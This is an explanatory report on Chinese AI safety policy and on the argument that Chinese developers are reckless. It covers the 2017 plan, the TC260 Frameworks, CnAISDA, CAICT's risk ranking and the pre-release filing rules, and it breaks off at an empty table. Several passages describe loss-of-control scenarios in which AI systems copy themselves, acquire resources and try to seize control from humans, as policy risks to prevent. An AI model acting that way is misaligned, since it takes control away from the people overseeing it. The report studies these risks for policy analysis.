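# China's AI safety governance and the claim that Chinese developers are reckless

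## The claim about Chinese AI developers and who makes AI policy in China

China and the United States build the world's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Chinese companies trail the best American ones by a narrow margin and often release their models for anyone to download. Several government bodies regulate what these companies offer to the Chinese public. How careful China is about AI's dangers matters abroad, partly because a large cyberattack or an engineered disease would spread across borders, and partly because American politicians cite China when deciding how strictly to regulate American companies.

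### The argument and Tse's reply

In American debate, the argument is roughly that China does not care about AI safety, so rules or restraint at home only hand China the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a short version on 15 September 2026, three days after Dario Amodei, who heads the American developer Anthropic, had called for a slower pace. According to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters, "We cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI," because the country would then lose its edge to China, and added that AI companies can regulate themselves. *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026) reports that he had given much the same answer about regulation in general two days earlier. It is odd to use the same argument against both, because a moratorium stops work altogether, while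 a testing rule may delay a release by a few weeks.

Johnson's sentence contains no claim about how careful Chinese developers are. That premise tends to stay unstated until someone writes out the steps of the argument. Thompson (2026) did so in *How China Thinks About AI* after hearing them often: America has to slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does too, and China won't, so America can't.

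People believe the step about China for different reasons. Some think Chinese developers are reckless, while others expect a rival to compete whether or not it is careless. One argument for American leadership in Anthropic's *2028* (2026) is that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI for repression and to shift the balance of power between nations. That argument would hold even if every Chinese laboratory were careful.

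Brian Tse answered the recklessness version in Time magazine in August 2025. He founded and runs Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that studies AI safety in China and tests models. Tse, in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, called the argument wrong and dangerous, and offered a list of evidence:

- Ding Xuexiang, in Tse's words China's top tech official, told the Davos forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.
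- Xi Jinping chaired a study session of the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, in April 2025 and warned of "unprecedented" risks from AI.
- The National Emergency Response Plan lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks.
- Regulators require safety assessments before the release of generative AI, and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant products from the market.
- China issued more national AI standards in the first half of 2025 than in the previous three years together, and Chinese technical papers on the safety of advanced AI more than doubled in a year.

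This evidence refutes the claim that China doesn't care about AI safety, but it is weaker evidence about the gravest dangers. The number of standards doesn't show what they cover, and papers show what researchers study but not what companies do before a release. It is also unclear whether the product removals addressed those dangers. The internet regulator ran another campaign in April 2026, and its targets included missing registrations, unlabelled AI content and false information, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. A regulator that can pull thousands of products has real power over the industry, but it may never have used that power against a model that helps someone make a weapon.

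In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) took a middle position. They saw real movement among Chinese researchers and institutions, but judged that the safety of the most advanced systems came second to AI development and economic growth. Commentators also disagree about how much China still needs to be persuaded of the risks. Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, wrote that China still had to be made "properly scared", but a column in Jewish World Review said that convincing China to take the risks seriously was not the challenge.

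### Four claims inside the word "reckless"

Part of the trouble is that "reckless" bundles together several claims, and someone can be right about one of them and wrong about the next. Four of them are open to evidence:

1. The Chinese state neglects catastrophic risk.
2. Chinese developers release models without testing for it.
3. Chinese models have weaker safeguards than American ones.
4. Open-weight releases from China put dangerous capabilities beyond recall.

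Catastrophic risk means the risk of harm on a national or global scale. The usual examples are AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop an AI system. A government can regulate AI heavily and still neglect these risks. In ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, one contributor counted dozens of Chinese regulatory documents and thought the rules on generative AI were well built, but found that they mostly do not anticipate the technology's medium- and long-term results. The volume of Chinese regulation is therefore weak evidence of how China handles catastrophic risk. Better evidence is whether its plans and rules name catastrophic risks, and whether anyone has to act on them.

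The testing claim concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at their date. A company that never tested its model and a company that tested it but kept the results private look the same from outside, so published reports show only the minimum amount of testing that took place. Some Chinese laboratories may skip testing because they expect to rely on American work. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as "fast followers" who expect to use the results after the Americans deal with the hard problems of alignment and security. A laboratory that skipped testing for this reason would be doing so more to save effort than out of indifference to safety, but it would still be releasing an untested model.

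Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests or limit what it can do, and a jailbreak is an input designed to bypass them. The claim about safeguards is the easiest of the four to measure, because a tester can give Chinese and American models the same requests and jailbreaks and count the failures. The comparison is fair only between models of similar age and ability. What a model can do once its safeguards fail also matters, because a model that can't provide useful information about pathogens does little harm by answering questions about them.

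Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repair or withdraw it, but released weights can't be recalled, and a user with modest skill can train the safeguards away. Leavy (2026) points out in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that Amodei's plan assumes an owner who can withdraw a model, which open-weight models don't have. But Leavy concludes that America should compete harder in open weights, because users downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models three billion times in six months. Anyone who agrees with him can hardly criticize China for open release in itself. The charge of recklessness then depends on how dangerous a given model was when its developer released it.

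### Why restraint would not be pointless even so

People infer from these claims that American restraint, or an agreement with China, would achieve nothing. Even if all four claims are true, the inference needs more premises, and most of those are open to doubt.

American models carry risks of their own, contrary to the premise that the danger comes from whichever country is less careful. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Better testing in California lowers the risk from Californian models whatever happens in Hangzhou. Two months earlier, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had set out a three-step plan in which only the last step needs Beijing's participation. The steps are outside evaluators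 with employee-like access to each company, then common standards and limits on pace among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as that is possible.

A side that holds back loses ground if its rival keeps going. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, told Thompson that this dynamic is real. But he doubted that superintelligence would give its first owner a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else, an idea that makes the loss from holding back look infinite. Some DeepSeek staff describe the same dilemma from the Chinese side. In a blog post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), the DeepSeek researcher Liu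 Shengyu wrote that if he slacked off, other companies would build the same models anyway. "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," he concluded, and he named Anthropic as the company he least wanted in front.

How much the United States would lose by slowing AI development depends on the size and kind of its lead over China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, argues that it can slow down and stay ahead. He says the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power, which amounts to a lead of several years, while the lead in research and development is only a few months. Capping the computing power that laboratories use for research, but not the use of finished models, would then give up the smaller lead and keep the larger one. This argument depends on the lead in chips and would weaken if China obtained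 many more of them. If Chinese laboratories are fast followers that copy American ones, a slowdown would also leave them less to copy but give them time to catch up, and it isn't obvious which effect would be larger.

American rules could also apply to foreign firms' models. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* proposes a testing regime that would cover Chinese open models through the companies that distribute them. Cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face would have to confirm that a foreign model had passed American safety certification before hosting it. This would do little against a determined attacker, who can find a copy elsewhere, but it would affect the ordinary businesses that build products on Chinese models.

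If China is careless about AI safety, that is as much a reason to seek an agreement as to give up on one, and two proposals do not require China to be cautious already. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends "AI safety in parallel", in which each government acts at home out of self-interest. Talks then have the modest aims of making systems in both countries safer and letting each side learn which precautions the other takes or omits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, relies on pressure instead. He expects China to refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both sides.

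There are serious objections to a deal. ChinaFile reports that critics expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about export controls. Verification is also hard. Both objections would apply even if China were careful, since a government can take a danger seriously and still cheat. The claim that Chinese developers are reckless works best as an argument against a long halt by the United States alone with a careless rival close behind, because the world might still get the dangerous model, somewhat later, from the developer who takes fewer precautions. It is a very weak argument against a testing requirement.

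### One word for safety and security

Translation complicates any check of what the Chinese state does about catastrophic risk, because Chinese has a single word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In AI policy it covers accidents, misuse, cyberattack and threats to the political order, and translators have to pick an English word each time. It becomes "security" in the name of China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, but "safety" in the title of that committee's AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures. Sometimes translators use both words. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) discusses a Chinese pledge on testing AI models, and the pledge's English version promises "AI safety and security".

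Critics who know that Chinese regulators censor chatbots tend to read *anquan* as censorship, so they dismiss documents that also deal with weapons or loss of control. Defenders wrongly count every *anquan* rule as a sign of concern about catastrophe, even rules about what a chatbot may say on politics. Tse's point about the emergency plan has this second weakness, because the listing alone does not show which danger officials had in mind. The only way to tell is to look at what each document says companies should test or prevent.

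The two meanings also overlap in practice. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, observes that officials obsessed with control have little incentive to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if that threatens the Party's grip on power. Concern for political order could therefore lead the government to take loss of control seriously, even while some officials dismiss talk of extinction as American fearmongering.

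### Who decides, and with what force

China has no dedicated AI regulator. The Party leadership under Xi sets the direction, and a number of bodies work out the rest within their own fields:

- The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has led the drafting of most AI rules. It also enforces them and runs the filing procedure through which public AI services must pass.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes the AI industry and takes part in work on standards and ethics.
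- The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, supports AI infrastructure.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research and innovation policy.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles trade, including export controls. When Amodei's September essay asked Washington to stop selling advanced chips to China, this ministry gave the answer, as Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported.
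- TC260 writes technical standards and the Framework.

Several of these bodies exist mainly to make the industry grow, so a statement from one of them is not automatically the policy of the whole government. The form of a document matters as much as its sender. Drawing mostly on Legal 500, the ranks look like this:

| Kind of document | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Binding, and superior to the other kinds | Cybersecurity Law |
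| Departmental rules, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | CAC and other ministries, sometimes jointly | Binding within their scope | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
| Mandatory national standard (GB) | Standardization Administration of China | Binding in its area | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-generated content |
| Recommended national standard (GB/T) | Standardization Administration of China | Voluntary, but regulators refer to it when they judge compliance | GB/T 45654-2025, on security requirements for generative AI services |
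| Framework | TC260 | None, though it influences later rules and standards | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The laws passed by China's legislature contain little detail about AI. An article added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 directs the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but it gives companies no specific duties. A general AI law has been on the legislature's work plans for 2025 and 2026, but there is no official draft. The departmental rules are far more specific but narrower in scope. The 2023 measures apply to services for the Chinese public and exclude research that the public cannot access. The Framework covers the widest range of AI risks, but companies are not legally required to follow it.

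### The main developers

Five companies come up most often in arguments about Chinese recklessness.

- DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, makes the open-weight V4 models. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, aims at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most fields.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen family and keeps its most powerful model closed.
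- Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi models.
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and offers its strongest models mainly as a closed service.

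## How AI risk entered Chinese national policy, 2017 to 2025

China's first national plan for AI was mostly about growth. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT appeared. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives its targets in English:

| By | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries | Rules and oversight |
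|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws and norms, and a capacity to assess and control AI security |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws and norms |

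The State Council expected AI to change employment, threaten privacy and strain both the law and international relations, and it wanted development to stay "safe, reliable, and controllable". It also called for a security supervision and evaluation system, with early warning, test methods and oversight from the design of an algorithm to its use. It told officials to concentrate on jobs in the near term and social ethics in the long term, so it did not have catastrophic risk in mind. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, thinks that Party leaders who used "controllable" in those years were mainly concerned with national security and sovereign control over the technology, not with whether the systems were technically safe.

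The plan imposed duties on the government but did not require developers to test or report anything. The Ministry of Science and Technology had to set up an office to carry it out, and officials had to write annual implementation plans and assess their progress.

In June 2019, a government expert committee published eight principles for "responsible AI", including that systems should be secure and controllable. The committee also called for continued research into "potential future risks from increasingly advanced AI" (DigiChina, *Translation*, 2019). Its Ethical Norms of September 2021 came much closer to the idea of loss of control. The committee wrote that people should have the right to shut down an AI system at any time, and that everyone who manages, develops, supplies or uses AI should "ensure that AI is always under human control". Sheehan considers this the first hint that worries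 about the most advanced AI had entered Chinese policy.

Compliance with the 2021 ethical norms for AI was voluntary. *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), a translation by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, notes that the committee that issued the norms named no means of enforcement and no penalties. Ethics review became a formal procedure in 2023, when trial measures made institutions primarily responsible for reviewing their own research. In April 2026, ten agencies issued review rules specifically for AI, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026).

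### The 2023 case that China courts disaster

In mid-2023, Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, American researchers at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, looked at China's record and argued that the danger of AI accidents was most severe there and could spill well beyond its borders (*China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Foreign Affairs, 2023). They focused on nearer-term accidents, such as the creation of a deadly pathogen or a cyberattack that runs out of control and takes down power grids, and left hostile superintelligence aside.

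Drexel and Kelley began with an Ipsos survey published in 2022, in which nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, against 35 percent of Americans. They blamed this optimism on "disaster amnesia": the state suppresses news of accidents, so the public can't demand change and officials don't have to learn from them. After the poisoned infant formula of 2008 and the high-speed train collision near Wenzhou in 2011, the government publicised reforms that had little effect on safety. Drexel and Kelley thought ambition added to the danger, because a country trying to catch up accepts more risk than the country in the lead. Their extreme example was the Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt at rapid industrialisation, which ended in a famine that killed an estimated 30 million people.

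Drexel and Kelley's last evidence was about how China handles accidents. Chinese officials have reason to hide bad news from their superiors, and this turns accidents into disasters. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months. It then spent $850 million on public health mechanisms to prevent another cover-up, and still lost critical weeks at the start of Covid-19. Drexel and Kelley conceded that China's AI drive had not yet produced a crisis, but predicted that Beijing's response to one would be "calamitous".

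The argument is much stronger about how officials would respond to an accident than about how likely one is. Officials who hid an epidemic could well hide an AI accident too. But the SARS cover-up is very weak evidence of whether a laboratory in Hangzhou tests its models, and Ipsos surveyed the public, not the engineers. The prediction is also hard to check, because it can't be proved wrong until there is a crisis. The secrecy that Drexel and Kelley describe would hide smaller accidents, so a public record with no accidents would prove little.

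They anticipated the objection that China was quicker than America to regulate AI, and replied that much of that regulation aimed only to keep companies obedient to the government and able to compete with Western firms. This was largely fair for the binding rules of the time. The CAC had by then regulated recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and Sheehan finds that the "security evaluations" in those rules were meant to stop politically sensitive content and violations of citizens' economic and social rights.

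Drexel and Kelley wanted tighter limits on the flow of easily weaponised AI research to China, but also global safety standards. They advised American companies and the American government to strengthen their own safety work, and wrote that the United States faced a high risk of damaging failures because it was ahead.

### Chinese scientists who warned of catastrophe

Their article's claim that China sees experimental technologies as "largely risk-free" was already out of date. In the same month, several leading Chinese academics signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, had drafted the statement.

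Some Chinese scientists had been writing about AI risk for years. In 2021 Gao Wen, a laboratory director and dean at Peking University, co-wrote a paper on the possibility that an AI system could improve itself until it far surpassed human abilities. He and his co-authors wrote that without sufficient countermeasures, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Gao had unusual access to China's top leaders. When Sheehan wrote about him in 2024, he was the only scientist who had led a Politburo study session on AI.

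Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and many founders of Chinese AI start-ups studied in his undergraduate programme. In October 2023 he co-wrote a paper with the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio that warned of human extinction and asked big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue Lan, who had chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, was another co-author. In July 2024 Yao spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's most prominent AI gathering. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, quote him as saying that humans had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "Certainly, if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated."

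Zhou Bowen, director of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory, complained the same month that only 1 percent of investment went to AI safety, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024). Scientists disagreed about the risks. Gao told the Shanghai conference that human-level AI was a distant possibility. Zhang Bo, a founder of the field in China, worried in 2022 that people had already lost control of rather stupid machines, but at the time he dismissed the risk that anyone would use AI to create weapons.

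Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on Zhang, Zhou and a third scientist, Huang Tiejun, gives a good reason to doubt that all this was meant for foreigners. Most of the speeches and articles it draws on were in Chinese, for Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad, so they would have been ineffective as propaganda aimed at Americans. The essay does acknowledge that some experts may talk about AI safety out of vanity, to join a global class of far-sighted technologists.

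Spending is better evidence of sincerity than speeches, and the evidence here is mixed. Zhou's laboratory supports one of the largest groups of AI safety researchers in China. Huang, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, wrote about a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015 and signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. But his academy has produced little safety research. Zhang is chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, so he gains when people worry about AI. Their reasoning can also be weak. Huang co-wrote a 2021 paper on countermeasures to advanced AI, apparently the same paper as Gao's, which Logogram found rambling and confused in its use of the word "consciousness".

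Most of these scientists probably meant what they said. Their opinions also count for more in Beijing than a professor's would in Washington because, as Sheehan explains, academics fill the government's advisory bodies while Chinese executives mostly stay out of public policy debates. But the government can listen to scientists for years without doing what they ask.

### The Third Plenum and the first Framework

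Official language began to change in late 2023. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of proposals to other countries, repeated the 2021 wording about human control, and weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Sheehan thought China might have signed mainly to keep its place in international discussions. Neither document created duties for Chinese companies.

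The Party's decision of July 2024 is better evidence, because it was about domestic policy. It came from the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Party's Central Committee held about once every five years to set the direction of economic and social policy. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* counts 300 reform measures in the decision, with a deadline of 2029. One of them, in the official English version, is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence".

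Because *anquan* is ambiguous, Sheehan considered where the clause appears in the resolution. It is in a subsection on public security, after food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster prevention, while a different section covers content produced by generative AI. He concluded that the leadership had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, not censorship. His reading is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish which threats the leadership meant. The Party's explanatory text mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. An article in the People's Daily, the Party newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology" and controllable large models, but it was written by a senior official in Jiangsu province and isn't an authoritative interpretation of the resolution.

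The resolution committed the Party and the state to building an oversight system by 2029. It did not specify which risks the system would cover or what companies would have to do.

In September 2024 TC260, the standards committee, published the AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0. China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) treated it as an early sign of what the system might look like. The long list of risks in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) includes biased training data, leaked trade secrets, "cognitive warfare" and foreign export restrictions on chips, as well as two catastrophic risks. One is that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to design, obtain and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The other is that AI systems might one day acquire resources on their own, copy themselves and try "to seize control from humans".

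The proposed remedies are uneven. Against weapons, TC260 wanted developers to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training, and to get better at tracing how customers use a system. It listed loss of control last among the "ethical risks", and the technical measures for that group, filtering out discrimination and preparing emergency controls for important sectors, would do little to stop a system that was trying to escape. The chapter on governance is more promising. It proposed requiring registration for AI systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity, along with proof that they are protected throughout their life cycle. That would have been a real duty, aimed at the most capable models, but TC260 gave no figure for the threshold. The Framework is also voluntary, so companies could ignore its advice to run regular safety tests.

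### An institute to speak for China

By early 2025 the United States, Britain and several other countries had AI safety institutes, government bodies that work to reduce AI risks and in some cases test advanced models. Several Chinese groups wanted to become China's equivalent, and new institutions appeared in Beijing and Shanghai. These efforts led to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the AI summit in Paris.

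CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions, so the government did not have to choose a winner. Tsinghua University is at its centre and provides its address and telephone number. Other members include:

- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and Shanghai AI Laboratory
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under the industry ministry that tests AI models
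- the China Center for Information Industry Development, also under the industry ministry, which had little earlier connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suspect that its job may be to speak for industrial development.

Some of these members test models, including for dangerous chemical advice, but CnAISDA itself does not, and the quality of the members' tests is sometimes unclear. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time employees. CnAISDA's website existed only in English, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

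CnAISDA's relationship to the state is also unclear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who announced the association abroad, wrote that it had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which ministry had given it. CnAISDA's launch document called for international agreement on red lines and for early warning thresholds for systems that could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". But the association can't impose such thresholds on Chinese companies, and no developer has to give it a model to test. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expected a new China-backed international organisation to take over CnAISDA's role abroad.

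CnAISDA is weak evidence of precaution inside China. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backed it largely to have a place in international discussions. They also think it gave more standing to people who had warned of catastrophe for years, and that these people may have influenced the leadership.

### The Politburo session and Framework 2.0

A possible sign of influence was the Politburo's study session of April 2025, only the second it had held on AI. Xi warned there of "unprecedented" risks, a remark Tse cited in his Time article, and the official summary called for "systems for technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". These measures are more concrete than the Third Plenum's clause and suit a danger that might appear suddenly, but they gave work to officials, not developers. The leadership uses study sessions to tell the bureaucracy what it wants, and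 companies are affected only when an agency turns those wishes into rules.

Including risk was more impressive because it would have been easy to leave out at the time. DeepSeek's R1 model had caused a sensation in January 2025, Xi had met the company's founder, and the leadership was pushing hard for fast adoption of AI across the economy.

TC260 released Framework 2.0 in September 2025 together with China's computer emergency response centre, under the guidance of the CAC. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, describe it as a substantial update, and some Chinese commentators went further. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, credited it with bringing existential risks into policy considerations. That is too generous to the new version, because TC260 had already named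 both weapons and loss of control in 2024. Even the advice to remove weapons data from training was a year old. What changed was the level of detail:

- *CBRN misuse.* Version 2.0 explains how the danger could arise. Terrorists might obtain knowledge about weapons through models that search documents while they answer. TC260 calls this "loss of control" over weapons knowledge, an unlucky phrase, since it means that knowledge spreads and not that an AI system escapes.
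- *Loss of control over AI.* A new appendix puts human control first among its principles and wants people to keep the final decision at critical stages. For extreme situations it proposes circuit breakers and "one-click control", meaning ways to stop a system quickly.
- *Open-source models.* Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Flaws in a base model can spread to everything that people build on it, and criminals can more easily train "malicious models" of their own.

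A year after Framework 1.0, TC260 had named one of the main dangers of China's open releases but proposed almost nothing to address it. The committee recommended better assessment of how flaws pass from base models to later ones, which may help an honest company that inherits a defect but does not address criminals who remove the safeguards on purpose.

Sheehan and Singer also judged that the Framework was written mainly for a domestic audience, which matters because a text written for diplomats would reveal less about policy at home. Both versions have official English translations, and TC260 presented the first as a contribution to Xi's global initiative. But it released the second during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later, and the first had already led to Chinese standards. Their view is consistent with a commentary on the CAC's website,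 in which Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote that the Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, as China Daily reported.

Framework 2.0 is also voluntary, so its effect depends on how regulators and standards committees apply it, and they can move quickly. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 had a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and rules on labelling AI-generated content were in force within a year. Version 2.0 introduced a scheme for grading risks by a system's intelligence, its use and the scale of that use, and ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for the scheme. A third version followed in 2026. It may matter that labelling came first, because Sheehan and Singer note that control of political content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules, and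 they did not expect this to change.

### Loss of control as a "medium-low priority"

Two months after Framework 2.0, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that ranked risks by how urgently the government should deal with them. According to AI Safety in China, Concordia AI's newsletter, the ranking depends on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and how mature the technology is. Severe and likely harms from current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority. Loss of control over human-level AI, together with AI self-awareness, is a "medium-low priority", because CAICT considered it extremely severe but unlikely in the near term.

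CAICT also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation, so this does not amount to neglect. But its method underrates disasters that would come from technology still under development, because they score low on two of the three measures however bad they would be. That makes it a poor way to decide when to begin work that takes a decade, though it may be a sensible way to assign inspectors for next year.

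The report also omits CBRN risks, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public. It observes that foreign safety tests emphasise frontier risks, while Chinese tests focus more on whether a model follows Chinese laws, policies and values. CAICT's own testing had become less ambitious. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* notes that CAICT's April 2024 safety benchmark covered topics such as a model's "appeal for power". The update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact.

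CAICT's ranking is not a government decision, but the academy plays a central part in writing standards and testing models, and the report's four authors have affiliations that include the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. In a white paper on arms control the same week, the State Council warned of increasingly prominent risks at the intersection of AI and chemicals with both civilian and military uses. Concordia AI believes the white paper was the first document released directly by the central government to highlight this risk. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues do not mention risks from AI.

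China ended 2025 without a comprehensive AI law, although the 2017 plan had promised a first set of AI laws by that year. The State Council announced plans for an AI law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led the drafting of an unofficial model law, called for quick action. He also wanted a "safety valve", an explicit power for the State Council to suspend the development or deployment of AI that threatens human survival, with strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou acknowledged that Chinese legal scholars disagreed about whether the country needed a comprehensive AI law.

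## What an AI service must pass before release in China, 2022 to 2026

China has no general AI law, but before a company puts a chatbot online, it has to test the model against a long list of forbidden content, write up the results and let officials try the system. This procedure is called filing (*bei'an*, 备案). In 2022 it was little more than the paperwork its name suggests.

### From a form after launch to a test before it

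The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and three other agencies introduced filing for recommendation algorithms, the software that decides which videos or news items a user sees. The CAC's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) gave a provider ten working days *after* starting its service to file its name, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and a few other details. If the papers were complete, the regulator had 30 working days to issue a filing number. A provider that refused to correct a violation could be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan.

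Only services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities" had to file, meaning roughly those that can shape what many people think or get them to act together. The later rules on deepfakes and chatbots use the same wording, which suggests that regulators were worried about these capabilities.

Rules on "deep synthesis", the official term for deepfakes and other machine-made media, took effect in January 2023. The Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) required providers to label content that could mislead the public and to verify their users' identities. Companies that supply the technology to other providers now had to file too. App stores had to check a service's security assessment and filing, and could remove a service that had skipped them.

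Seven Chinese central government agencies then issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. The measures' filing rule does little more than refer back to the 2022 procedure. Read literally, it would let a company launch a chatbot and file ten days later.

In practice the CAC built something much stricter. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, draws on interviews from April to June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who guide companies through filing. It describes two parallel systems. The old algorithm filing was largely a formality, while under a new filing for large models, the authorities tested models repeatedly before release. The CAC had not given the new system its own name. "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may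 follow later," one lawyer said.

TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document known as TC260-003, set out detailed test requirements in February 2024. Its successor, the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 (Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers including Alibaba and DeepSeek helped to draft it. The standard is voluntary but was written to support filing, so a provider that ignores it may not know what the filing review will test.

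### Who has to file

The Interim Measures exempt companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. For everyone else the route depends on who controls the model, according to Sabio (2026), in *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with filing:

- A company that trains its own model, fine-tunes someone else's or runs an open-weight model on its own servers needs a full filing.
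- A company whose app merely calls a model that has already passed can usually register with the local regulator, which is quicker.
- A company that uses AI only among its own staff generally needs neither.

An app normally can't use the short route if it is built on a foreign model that has not passed, but foreign companies can complete a full filing. In July 2026 the CAC's list of newly filed services included Apple Intelligence, the AI features on Apple's devices.

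The boundary is less clear than the list suggests, as Bit Wise reports hearing of products intended only for business customers that apparently had to file as well. But the exemption for research and internal use is wide. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risk, because a laboratory may train an extremely capable model and let its own engineers use it for months without having to file. The Interim Measures also don't mention publishing a model's weights. They regulate services offered to the public, and the developer of a downloadable model need not be the company that runs the service.

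### Thirty-one risks

A provider tests for 31 risks, in five groups. The list is the same in the 2024 document and the 2025 standard, apart from small changes of wording:

| Group | Number of risks | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
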